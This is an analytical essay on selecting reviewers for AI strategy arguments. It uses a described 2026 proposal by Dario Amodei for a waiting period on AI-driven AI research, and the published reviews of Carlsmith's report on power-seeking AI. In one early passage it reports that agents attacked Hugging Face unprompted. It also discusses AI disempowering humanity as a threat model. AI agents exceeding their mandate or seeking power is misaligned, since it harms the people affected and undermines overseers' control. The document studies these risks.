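# Choosing critics for AI strategy arguments: insiders, outsiders and the terms of review

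## What an AI strategy argument is, and who counts as an insider to it

An AI strategy argument is a chain of premises about AI's future that ends in a claim about what someone should do or prioritise. A government may rely on one to decide whether to pass a law, and a foundation may use one to decide what to fund. The premises are mostly predictions about matters such as how fast AI will improve or how rival companies will behave, so people who have to act on the argument often want a critic to go through it first. A commissioned review is written criticism of the argument that an author, funder or editor has asked a named person to produce.

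The commissioner usually thinks of the choice as one between insiders and outsiders. An insider works in the community that produced the argument and already accepts most of the premises under test, and so is unlikely to question them. An outsider comes from another field or community and does not start from those premises, but may not know the background literature and may misread the argument, objecting to a claim that it does not make or need. Both labels are too coarse to fit a whole argument, as a proposal from late 2026 shows.

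### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage.

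On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law for frontier AI companies with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and "pacing the frontier". According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the last principle would block companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

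The speed limit is a waiting period. In a passage that Häggström (2026) quotes at length in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Amodei treats AI's part in AI research as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks this may become possible in the near future and that no company should do it. To draw a line in between, he proposes that a company which has trained a significantly more capable model should wait, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", before using it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. Parekh notes that safety and security staff may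 still use the new model during that time.

Amodei does not number his premises, and another reader might cut the case up differently. But the recommendation seems to rest on something like these six:

1. AI already speeds up AI research a good deal, and without a brake the process could soon outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.
2. Developers and evaluators can learn enough in the extra time to make the next models noticeably safer.
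3. A wait of 60 to 90 days per model delays dangerous capabilities by long enough to matter.
4. Rivals will not use the wait to get ahead. The law would bind American competitors, and the lead over China is long enough to spend some of it.
5. A government can write such a rule, detect violations and act in time.
6. Careful developers can make the risks of AI very small, so slowing down is better than stopping.

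Amodei argues for some of these and mostly asserts others. He supports his view on the value of time by writing that people could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of 2023, but can learn a lot about how AI goes wrong from current models. He offers much less support for the claim that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complains about this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

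### Three things a review can test

A reviewer can ask whether an argument's premises are true, and there is now real evidence for the premise about research speed. According to Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's own figures, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, as Fudan also notes. A better measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The critics in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* doubted that AI would soon improve itself. METR's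 finding answers part of that doubt, but it doesn't show how far a near-doubling of speed, with people still in charge, is from a model that builds its successor unaided.

A reviewer can also grant the premises and ask whether the conclusion follows. In September Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested whether the November proposal would delay superintelligence by that much. Using a takeoff model, which simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over AI research, they found that a 60-day wait for each model adds up to a delay of about four months. The delay is so short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. This is a serious shortfall, but it is more a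 reason not to rely on the wait alone than a reason to reject it, since Amodei offers it alongside four other principles and leaves an agency free to extend it.

The same number shows that two of the premises are in tension. By Parekh's account, Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If China did not slow down too, a four-month delay would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead, and a delay long enough to gain a year would use up all of it.

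An AI strategy argument also rests on facts and calculations, and outsiders can check some of them. Häggström, who thinks Amodei's plan will probably end in catastrophe, calculated that Anthropic's own 14-day wait would gain 84 days, 14 for each of six more generations of models. To be generous, he assumed that research stops completely during each wait. Gould and Bostock let research continue on older models and get 37 days. The two calculations may not end at quite the same milestone, but that assumption probably explains most of the difference. Any careful, numerate reader could have spotted the assumption without a background in AI, though judging whether METR measured research speed properly takes a specialist.

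### Why the choice of critic matters so much

In a field where experiments settle questions quickly, a badly chosen reviewer does limited harm. If a referee approves a faulty chemistry result, another laboratory will eventually fail to repeat it. Nobody can check the waiting period that way. Congress would have to decide before anyone had seen a model build its successor unaided. If it passed the law and no disaster followed, people could still disagree about whether the wait had prevented one or there had never been any danger.

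Some evidence will arrive earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment that may grow longer. After a few models, Anthropic should know how much the wait slows research. But one company's voluntary wait cannot show how rivals would respond to a law or whether the chance of catastrophe fell. On those questions, written criticism is most of the checking anyone can do before the decision. Critics' mistakes are not corrected quickly either, so bad objections can also persist.

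Leaving the job to volunteers does not solve this. Within two days of the November essay, Häggström, Mowshowitz and the forecaster Eli Lifland had all published detailed replies, and all three already believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic. People who believe that are more likely to take the time to reply to such an essay. This is a selection effect, a pattern in a group's opinions caused by who joins or leaves the group rather than by the evidence. People who doubted the danger were easy to find elsewhere. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had said in September that "this is becoming a panic", in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. But that remark is only an opinion about the risk, and is of little use to someone who wants to know which premise is wrong.

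### Insiders to a premise

Suppose the commissioner asks an evaluator from METR to review the argument. This person is as much of an insider as anyone on what evaluators can learn in 60 to 90 days. METR is Amodei's example of an organisation that could embed staff in AI companies, and someone who does that work presumably believes it is informative. But the same person is an outsider on enforcement. An evaluator may know no more than a well-informed newspaper reader about whether a statute can define "significantly greater capabilities" in words that hold up in court, or whether an agency could hire the people to enforce it.

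Specialists in technology policy are in the reverse position. They have the knowledge to judge the enforcement premise, but their expertise gives them no special standing on how much AI speeds up research. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, for example, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the US government keeps regulating new technology with laws written for other purposes and industries, and that Congress should establish a new expert agency. They accept much of the enforcement premise, since they would not call for a new agency unless they believed a well-designed one could do the job. To test that premise, a commissioner might look for someone who has seen such agencies fail.

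Amodei is likewise an insider to some parts of his argument and an outsider to others. He runs a company that measures its own research speed, but he has never had to enforce a federal rule. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If the comparison is fair, the proposal's own author has given a reason to doubt that a government could act in time.

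So nobody is an insider or an outsider to the argument as a whole. It is more useful to ask which premises a critic already accepts. Intellectual distance, which is how far a reviewer's expertise lies from the subject of the work, also has to be judged premise by premise, and it is separate from agreement. Mowshowitz follows the AI industry closely and supports Amodei on liability and on leaving states free to pass stricter laws. Yet he rejects, with an insider's knowledge of the subject, the premise that good practice and moderate caution can bring the risks down to an acceptable level.

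### Two ways to fail

Gould and Bostock's calculation shows how a competent review can leave a premise unexamined. They took the takeoff model as given and set aside whether a year or two would be enough time to reduce the risk. They were open about both limits, which are reasonable for a short post. But a commissioner who had only their review would learn nothing about whether extra time makes AI safer, which is the point of the proposal. A second review might not help much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, which seems to confirm the four-month figure. However, Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, whose model Gould and Bostock used. If that model is wrong about how research speeds up, both estimates are probably wrong in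 the same direction. Similar critics tend to overlook the same flaws, and these correlated misses make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

The opposite failure is to attack a claim that the author never made. Lifland objects that Amodei seems to think the risks can become very small without relying on international coordination, then concedes that Amodei "doesn't explicitly say this". Amodei restates his three-step plan near the start of the November essay, and the third step is coordination with China. Lifland may be right that Amodei gives this step too little weight. But the case for a waiting period does not depend on a domestic slowdown being enough, so refuting that claim would not refute the case. Lifland knows this literature very well, which suggests that insiders can misread an argument too.

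### What a commissioner has to decide

A commissioner first decides who is eligible to review an argument, based on which premises are most in doubt. The reviewers of Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI assessed its argument premise by premise, and a commissioner can choose reviewers premise by premise too. They need not be AI experts, and some may be superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts.

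Next, someone has to choose reviewers from the eligible pool. An author can unintentionally favour friendly ones, while a funder may not know who is competent. The panel also needs a mix of expertise. A panel made up only of takeoff modellers might miss problems with enforcement in Amodei's proposal, and adding another modeller would not fix that.

The commissioner then decides how much time each critic will spend. A few hours may be enough to check a multiplication. An outsider who must first learn the argument needs longer. An adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly design questions or tests to narrow their dispute, can take months. Much of that time goes into looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view of the main claim. One crux for the waiting period might be how far the newest model is ahead of the one already in use. If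 the gap were large, losing the new model for 60 days would slow research much more than Gould and Bostock found.

The last term of review is the right of reply, which determines whether the authors may see a criticism early, answer it, revise the work, have the last word or limit publication. The commissioner should settle this before anyone starts writing, because a critic who knows that the authors can block publication may write a different review.

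## Why people who know an argument well tend to accept it

A commissioner who wants a competent review will probably look first for people who know the argument well, and will find that most of them accept it. Their agreement may reflect the argument's quality, but it would also occur if the argument were bad and the people who disliked it had stopped reading.

*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a blog post in which the economist Philip Trammell describes how people who know an argument well come to be mostly those who accept it. Someone hears an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money, and a first round of argument for it. How convincing the round seems depends on its true strength plus some random error. Listeners who find it unconvincing leave. Those who stay raise their remaining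 objections, a believer answers with a second round, and so on. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening are believers, and hardly anyone else knows the later arguments.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, each of ten rounds persuades 80% of the people who hear it, and a person's reaction to one round is independent of their reactions to the others. Out of 1,000 people, 200 leave after the first round, 160 after the second and 128 after the third. After the tenth, about 107 remain and accept the whole case.

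Each of the 893 left over an objection that 80% of listeners would reject. A believer who meets any one of them can therefore say, correctly, that most people who heard the same round were satisfied with it. Yet if all 1,000 had to hear every round, 89% would still reject at least one of them. The people who left could even be mostly wrong about their own step and mostly right about the conclusion. If each step had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the rest, and the conclusion needed all ten, the conclusion would have only an 11% chance of being true. (Some arguments have more than one route to the conclusion, which would raise that figure.)

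Changing the strength of the rounds shows how little a commissioner can learn from agreement among the well informed:

| Share of listeners each round persuades | Hear the tenth round, out of 1,000 | Accept the whole case | Agreement among those who heard it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 134 | 107 | 80% |
| 90% | 387 | 349 | 90% |
| 95% | 630 | 599 | 95% |

From the top row to the bottom row, agreement among people who know the whole case rises from 80% to 95%, a difference that would be hard to detect in a small field. But the number of people who accept the case, out of the original thousand, rises more than fivefold. Counting the people who left would therefore be more informative than polling those who stayed, but usually nobody has kept count.

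The later steps also get the least hostile scrutiny, because everyone who reaches them has accepted the earlier ones. In Amodei's case for a waiting period, someone who doubts that AI will speed up AI research has no reason to work out whether an agency could enforce a 60-day wait. A specialist in regulation might give up at the claim about research speed and never reach the premise they know most about. The writer 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 quotes, adds that an off-putting early step makes this worse, because it leaves fewer people to object to what follows. 1a3orn compares this to advance-fee scams, whose implausible openings drive away everyone except the people likely to pay. An argument can filter its audience in the same way without anyone intending it.

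### "The critics have not engaged"

Believers often dismiss sceptics for not engaging with the arguments. On Trammell's model, most sceptics won't have engaged with them whether the argument is good or bad, so this can't help anyone decide which it is. It does matter for choosing a reviewer, since someone who left at the second round would need to read more before reviewing the seventh, but it is no reason to ignore the fact that they left.

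Trammell took this further in *Ingroup deference*, an essay on when effective altruists, members of a movement to find the best ways of doing good, should trust each other's unusual beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, while Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, thinks this much less likely. People sometimes say they can safely side with Yudkowsky because Zuckerberg has hardly studied the arguments.

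Trammell answers with a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people start from the same probabilities and update correctly on what they learn, and this is common knowledge between them. If they also have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities for some event, those probabilities must be equal. This holds even if one of them knows far more, because the other can learn from that person's opinion without hearing the reasons for it. Zuckerberg could therefore have moved towards Yudkowsky's view without reading anything. Since he didn't, he presumably suspects that Yudkowsky started from odd assumptions or reasoned badly, and his suspicion is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view. It is unclear how strong this evidence is, because Zuckerberg runs a company that builds AI and so has other motives for thinking it safe.

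### Critics who stayed and argued badly

Some sceptics criticise the argument rather than leaving quietly. The LessWrong user Raemon, replying to Noosphere89, recalled worrying at first that clever people might have made a complicated case convincing without its being true. Raemon's mind changed over about four years, partly from reading the critics, who "didn't seem to even understand or address the main points". On this view, bad criticism from people who did engage is evidence for the argument.

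Noosphere89 agreed that it was evidence but thought selection made it weak, and later cited Andy Masley's essay *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy* to explain why. Masley argues that most objections to any extreme idea will be bad, because few people know enough about a narrow subject to argue about it well. When he was 17, a conservative acquaintance attacked a nuclear disarmament deal with Russia by asking how America would then fight terrorists. Masley took this as a sign that conservatives were wrong in general, but now thinks he should have given it no weight.

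A bad objection to an argument is probably slight evidence that the argument is sound. Suppose that 95% of objections to a sound argument are bad, and 90% of objections to an unsound one. Each bad objection then raises the odds that the argument is sound by about 6%. Ten independent bad objections would raise the odds by about 70%, but critics borrow from each other, so the real increase would be smaller.

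What a weak objection shows about an argument depends on how the objection was selected. *Biased information as anti-information* models arguments as random draws from a distribution, some of which are withheld. A reader who knows about the filtering can rationally become more confident in a belief after hearing an argument against it. A weak objection in a comment thread is probably the first thing that came to mind. But if an able critic has spent a month trying to refute an argument and has found only a weak objection, there may be no strong one. Paying for serious criticism can therefore provide evidence that casual criticism cannot, even when the critic fails to refute the argument.

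Refuting weak objections can also make people too confident. In the discussion beneath Masley's essay, Noosphere89 gives an example from 2007 and 2008. Some people hoped that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what was right and do it. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, refuted that idea. Others thought an AI would harm people only if it hated them or someone had programmed it to kill. Instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals all give a system reason to acquire resources, refuted that view. Noosphere89 thinks believers in the danger then became much surer of it than these refutations justified. Neither idea shows that developers will build a system with dangerous goals.

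Raemon has since come across better critics, who addressed most of the real points. They did not change Raemon's view that AI is extremely risky, but some suggested other ways of looking at the problem that might change what people should do about it. This kind of criticism is valuable when reviewing a strategy argument, even if every premise about the danger holds up, because the argument ends in a recommendation.

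### Luck or temperament

In the worked example, the 107 believers are ordinary people who happened to find ten rounds in a row convincing. If real believers were like this, a new counterargument strong enough to persuade half of any audience should persuade about half of them. Anyone who has argued with committed believers will expect far fewer to change their minds, though some do so suddenly. One researcher reports dropping an entire view of AI alignment within two weeks in early 2022, mostly because of arguments that Quintin Pope made in shared documents.

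The model fits better if people differ in temperament. Suppose half of the 1,000 are receptive and accept each round 95% of the time, while the other half are wary and accept it 65% of the time. The first round still persuades 80% of the audience. About 306 people remain at the end, 299 of them receptive. A counterargument that persuades 80% of wary people and 20% of receptive ones would win over half of a fresh audience but only about a fifth of the people who remain.

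A shared temperament is a bigger problem for a commissioner than luck, because believers who share one are more likely to miss the same mistakes when they review the argument. If they came to accept it by luck, each was lucky at different points, so two of them might catch different mistakes.

Bias can also enter every step of an argument in amounts too small to notice. A consultant who had once worked for a medical-device company published a cost-effectiveness study of its product. About a decade later, he looked back at the study and found that he had unknowingly shaded almost every estimate slightly in the device's favour. Peer reviewers had missed this because each estimate was reasonable on its own. A critic who checks an AI strategy argument one premise at a time could miss the same kind of bias, so at least one reviewer should check whether the judgement calls, taken together, favour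 one side.

A shared temperament need not be a fault, since the people who stay may be better judges. Noosphere89 notes that where a few very able people make most of the progress, outsiders can hardly tell a small group that is right from one that is wrong because of how its members were selected. This defence seems more plausible in pure mathematics than in AI strategy. Noosphere89 quotes a view that machine learning depends less on rare ability than mathematics does, because experiment and engineering have mattered so much. Arguments about AI policy also have premises about legislatures and rival companies, which many people can judge.

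### Who writes the arguments

People who believe a claim have much more reason to write arguments for it than sceptics have to write arguments against it. The pseudonymous writer titotal, a sceptic about AI risk, makes this point in *Motivation gaps* (2024). Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has an obligation to warn others, raise money and prepare answers to common objections, while someone who thinks it won't has no such obligation and probably cares more about another cause. titotal compares this to the fact that Christians knock on doors and atheists don't, which is very little evidence about whether God exists.

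Funding was just as lopsided. In 2024 titotal estimated funding for AI safety at about half a billion dollars, spread across dozens of organisations, and knew of almost no organisation devoted to scepticism about existential risk from AI. titotal had earned nothing from writing numerous sceptical articles. People who attacked the case for existential risk at length in their spare time often did so out of anger, dislike or amusement, which helps to explain why so much of their writing was hostile or lazy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that built a systematic case against existential risk from AI, apart from a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, and had to take the arguments it examined from popular media.

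People who take the risk seriously dispute how much this matters. They point out that machine-learning researchers greatly outnumber them and have careers and salaries that depend on the field seeming safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long known for its pessimism, began as an effort to build advanced AI as fast as possible. Its staff say that Yudkowsky became alarmed when he examined that plan more closely, and that MIRI later lost its first big donor, Peter Thiel, for being too gloomy. People who take the risk seriously also argue that the main arguments on both sides are easy to find after decades of debate, so it hardly matters if one side is still producing more.

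MIRI's history is a fair reply to the claim that people worry about AI because they are paid to. The point about machine-learning researchers is weaker, because the easiest way for them to protect their careers was to ignore the subject, which produces no counterarguments. The decades of debate may well have turned up most of what there is to say about whether advanced AI is dangerous, but they can't have done so for a new proposal such as Amodei's waiting period.

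titotal expected technology companies to start paying for sceptical work once regulation threatened their profits, as fossil-fuel companies had paid for doubt about climate change. A law that could stop a company from training a model is that kind of threat. Such money would produce calmer and more careful criticism, but the critics would have a reason to agree with whoever paid them.

### Outsiders have been filtered too

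Choosing only critics who have never worked on AI risk can also skew the selection, because a forecaster who studies the question and becomes seriously worried may go to work on the problem and then count as an insider.

Suppose, again for illustration, that 1,000 forecasters look into AI risk, 100 of them become worried, and half of those change careers. A survey of the 950 who remain would show about 5% worried, although the evidence persuaded 10% of the original group. A few dozen departures would hardly change average opinion in a large group such as machine-learning researchers, but they could change it a good deal in a small group of elite forecasters. Because of these departures, forecasters' opinions are not a neutral baseline for judging how biased the insiders are, and a commissioner can't correct for the effect without knowing how many people have left.

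People on each side also attribute the other's views to self-interest. One side says safety researchers need the risk to be high to keep their jobs, and the other says AI developers need it to be low. Anyone can make this accusation against anyone, so it settles little without evidence about the particular person.

### What to ask a candidate

Trammell gives an example in *Ingroup deference* of how much we can learn from a person's history. Half of a population are sceptics, who initially give a claim a probability of 1/3. The other half are enthusiasts, who start at 1/2. One person, A, researches the claim. Everyone knows that such research has a one-in-ten chance of justifying an increase of 1/6, a one-in-ten chance of justifying a decrease of 1/6, and otherwise reveals nothing. Afterwards A puts the probability at 1/2.

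A could be a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing, and the enthusiast is eight times as likely. An onlooker who knows that A began as a sceptic should raise their own probability by 1/6. If the onlooker knows that A was an enthusiast all along, A's opinion gives them no reason to change it. An onlooker who doesn't know which A was should raise it by only 1/54, which is 1/6 multiplied by the 1/9 chance that A began as a sceptic.

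The most useful question to ask a candidate is what they believed before studying the subject and what changed their mind. Trammell mentions Tom Davidson, who wrote a long report on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth and had not been much of a believer in such things a few years earlier. His conclusion is more informative than the same conclusion from a lifelong enthusiast. Likewise, a sceptic who was once worried is more informative than one who always found the idea silly. People misremember their old opinions, so a commissioner should ask for old posts or forecasts where they exist.

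A reader of *Ingroup deference* objected that people can be right to hold unusual beliefs from the start. Effective altruists were more open than most to possibilities that sounded like science fiction, several of which have since come true. Trammell replied that everyone else can see that record too, so it can't by itself justify trusting the group more than others do. The record is also relevant to only some premises, such as those about the speed of AI progress.

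Someone choosing a critic can also ask how far the candidate read, which step they found hardest to accept, and what they would lose by changing their mind. One reader of Masley's essay proposed that anyone with a controversial opinion should be able to name their best critic, someone they would advise others to hear out at length. Another thought people could easily fake this, which is true, but a candidate who can't name anyone probably hasn't looked very hard for objections.

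### Finding the people who left

People who read a case and drop it rarely say so. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* is an exception. Its author, who lives in Finland, had contact with a local effective altruism group, read the material online and took an AI safety course organised from Cambridge, but still had no settled view. The organisers of such courses and reading groups can often give a commissioner the names of people who got most of the way through and then went back to other work. Academics who published one sceptical article and returned to their own subject are another possibility. Dissenting insiders are easier to find because they are still in the field. A survey can reach some people who would never write an essay. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts about their views and how various arguments shifted them.

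Asking for volunteers would bring the filter back, since people who want to look at the argument again are probably those who half-liked it the first time. It would be better to draw names at random from the list and pay enough that most of them agree. Each reader would then go through the whole argument, noting at every step whether they accept it and continuing even if they don't. This is close to something Trammell imagined, in which randomly chosen people have to hear a case to the end. It would show which steps people reject and produce comments on the later steps from readers who would otherwise never have reached them. With 20 readers and the numbers from the worked example, about four would reject the first step and only two would accept all ten.

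Some of these readers will not be able to point to a particular step. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Noosphere89's post, suggested that people may take in the arguments in no fixed order and eventually get fed up with the whole thing. He thought this made little difference to the model, but it matters in an interview, because a person who left that way may invent a reason when asked. Others will have left because they changed jobs or ran out of time, which is no evidence about the argument. A commissioner should find out why someone left before treating them as a sceptic.

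## Matching critics to premises: the reviews of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

Few people have put a single argument about AI's future before many kinds of critic and then published the results. The fullest example is the set of reviews of a report by Joe Carlsmith, then a senior research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In April 2021 he estimated the chance that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070. The report makes no recommendation, but its estimate matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on the problem.

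### Six steps to a catastrophe

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand what gaining power over people would let them do. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

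1. Timelines: by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to use (40%).
4. High-impact failures: some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth (65%).
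5. Disempowerment: this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: that loss will drastically reduce how good the future can be (95%).

Each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six are true, which is about 5% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). Carlsmith was not very sure of this, and his estimates ranged from about 0.1% at the low end to about 40% at the high end. In May 2022 he reported that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but the reviewers mostly responded to the 5% figure.

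### The reviewers and their numbers

In a questionnaire, Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to summarise the argument, comment on each part and give a probability for every premise. Carlsmith posted ten of the reviews in December 2021, with some of his replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021). He added Eli Lifland's review in 2022 and the philosopher Ben Levinstein's in 2023. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that form.

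Three of the reviews are especially detailed. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021). The other two, both titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*, are questionnaires that Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) and Ben Garfinkel (2021) completed.

Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to give a very similar survey to 21 superforecasters. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team and made their final forecasts in May 2023. The table gives the medians of the final forecasts as percentages.

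| Reviewer | Background | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Head of MIRI | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | AI forecaster | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | Forecaster | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | Philosopher | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
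| Nanda | AI safety researcher | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | Author | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | Philosopher | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | Philosopher of physics | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | Software engineer on an AI research team | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | Generalist forecasters, some with AI expertise | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
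| Aschenbrenner | Economics graduate, fairly new to the debate | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | AI governance researcher | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2 | Academic computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | none given | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| Thorstad | Philosopher | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

(Soares's premise figures are rough answers that he gave in passing, and his overall figure comes from a shorter version with three steps.)

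The highest overall probability is almost four million times the lowest. The twelve individual reviewers' estimates have a median of about 3% and a mean of about 17%, so a commissioner who wanted a single number could get very different ones depending on which average they used.

The reviewers' estimates for each premise are more informative than their totals. David Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at a total of 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought it unlikely that anyone could build such systems by 2070, but very likely that misaligned ones would do great damage. The engineer was almost sure that people could build them, but expected early warnings and feedback to prevent the damage.

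AI has advanced so fast since then that the timelines premise now looks close to certain. If we set it to 100% and leave the other premises unchanged, the engineer's total hardly moves, from 2.3% to 2.5%. Carlsmith's becomes 8%, and Wallace's rises to about 17% if we also assume that a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe. On that reading Wallace, who looked like a sceptic, was about twice as worried as Carlsmith about everything except timelines, which a review giving only a total of 2% would not have shown.

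### The case against multiplying steps

Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland, who gave the three highest overall risk estimates, all had doubts about dividing the risk into steps that must all hold. Soares called the problem the multi-stage fallacy. People who want to seem reasonable stay near 50% on an uncertain step. At 50% each, six steps multiply to about 1.5% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it reflected the method rather than the risk itself.

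The steps may also be more closely linked than people assume. If the first couple of surprising predictions on a list come true, whoever wrote the list probably understood something, so the later predictions deserve much higher probabilities than they first seemed to. Soares found the bias in his own answers. He got 77% from three steps and 69% from six, though his beliefs about AI were the same.

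Carlsmith had included an appendix that rephrased the premises as claims that things would go well. Soares thought this made no difference, because humanity then survives if any one of the claims is true, and someone who cautiously gives each of the six a 50% chance still gets a 63 in 64 chance of survival. He proposed instead listing things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Suppose survival requires twenty years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival.

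Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that survival needs all three. He also thought that some claims do depend on several separate things, such as the claim that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He had already warned, in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that not splitting a claim into parts can hide how much it requires.

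Lifland similarly objected that readers of the six premises tend to ask how likely a particular system is to take over. He argued that safety requires a situation in which none of a growing number of developers deploys a system that could. He compared this to board games, where players aim for positions from which they will probably win. Carlsmith agreed that such a stable state mattered, but he did not want to estimate the chance of a good future in general, which would have brought in misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI.

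The published numbers somewhat support Soares. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked directly, though part of that gap may arise because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. Most other reviewers apparently got their totals by multiplying their own answers, so those totals can't be used to test Soares's idea. Reviewers can also give answers far from 50%, as David Thorstad did when he gave 0.1% for alignment difficulty.

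A commissioner can easily check for this by asking each reviewer for an overall figure before showing them the steps. Including pessimists on the panel also helps. People look hardest for faults in a method when they dislike its answer, and the reviewers who thought 5% was too high had little reason to complain that multiplication makes risks look small.

### What the philosophers and superforecasters doubted

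Thorstad wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence. In 2023 he distinguished the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals, which is true of almost any agent, from the claim that the agent will try to disempower humanity, which does not follow from the first. Carlsmith later accepted that the usefulness of power is not enough. He agreed that the argument also needs a broad assessment of how hard it is to control an AI's objectives, abilities and circumstances, and he thought he should have said so more clearly. Thorstad continues this criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), arguing that the case for danger requires a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes one.

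Garfinkel, who had read earlier drafts and discussed them with Carlsmith, criticized the same part of the report with a different argument. He imagined trainers who punish an AI for anything close to violence and also for using fire exits, but who have only one fire exit to train it on. In a new building, the AI might use a fire exit but still never hurt anyone. Such a system is misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith called the example useful and said this part of the report needed more clarity. He also said that one of his main sources of optimism was the possibility of directly training out bad forms of power-seeking.

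The other philosophers raised a wider range of doubts. Wallace suspected that nobody could build such systems without also learning how their goals work, and doubted that developers would use anything as crude as training data to instil goals. Developers still rely heavily on it, so the second doubt looks weaker now. The anonymous engineer made a point similar to Wallace's first, that developers may need better control over AI decisions before they can make AI more capable. Levinstein asked for more on the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, and on people handing power to AI voluntarily. Christian Tarsney thought it plausible that humans ought to have given such systems power anyway.

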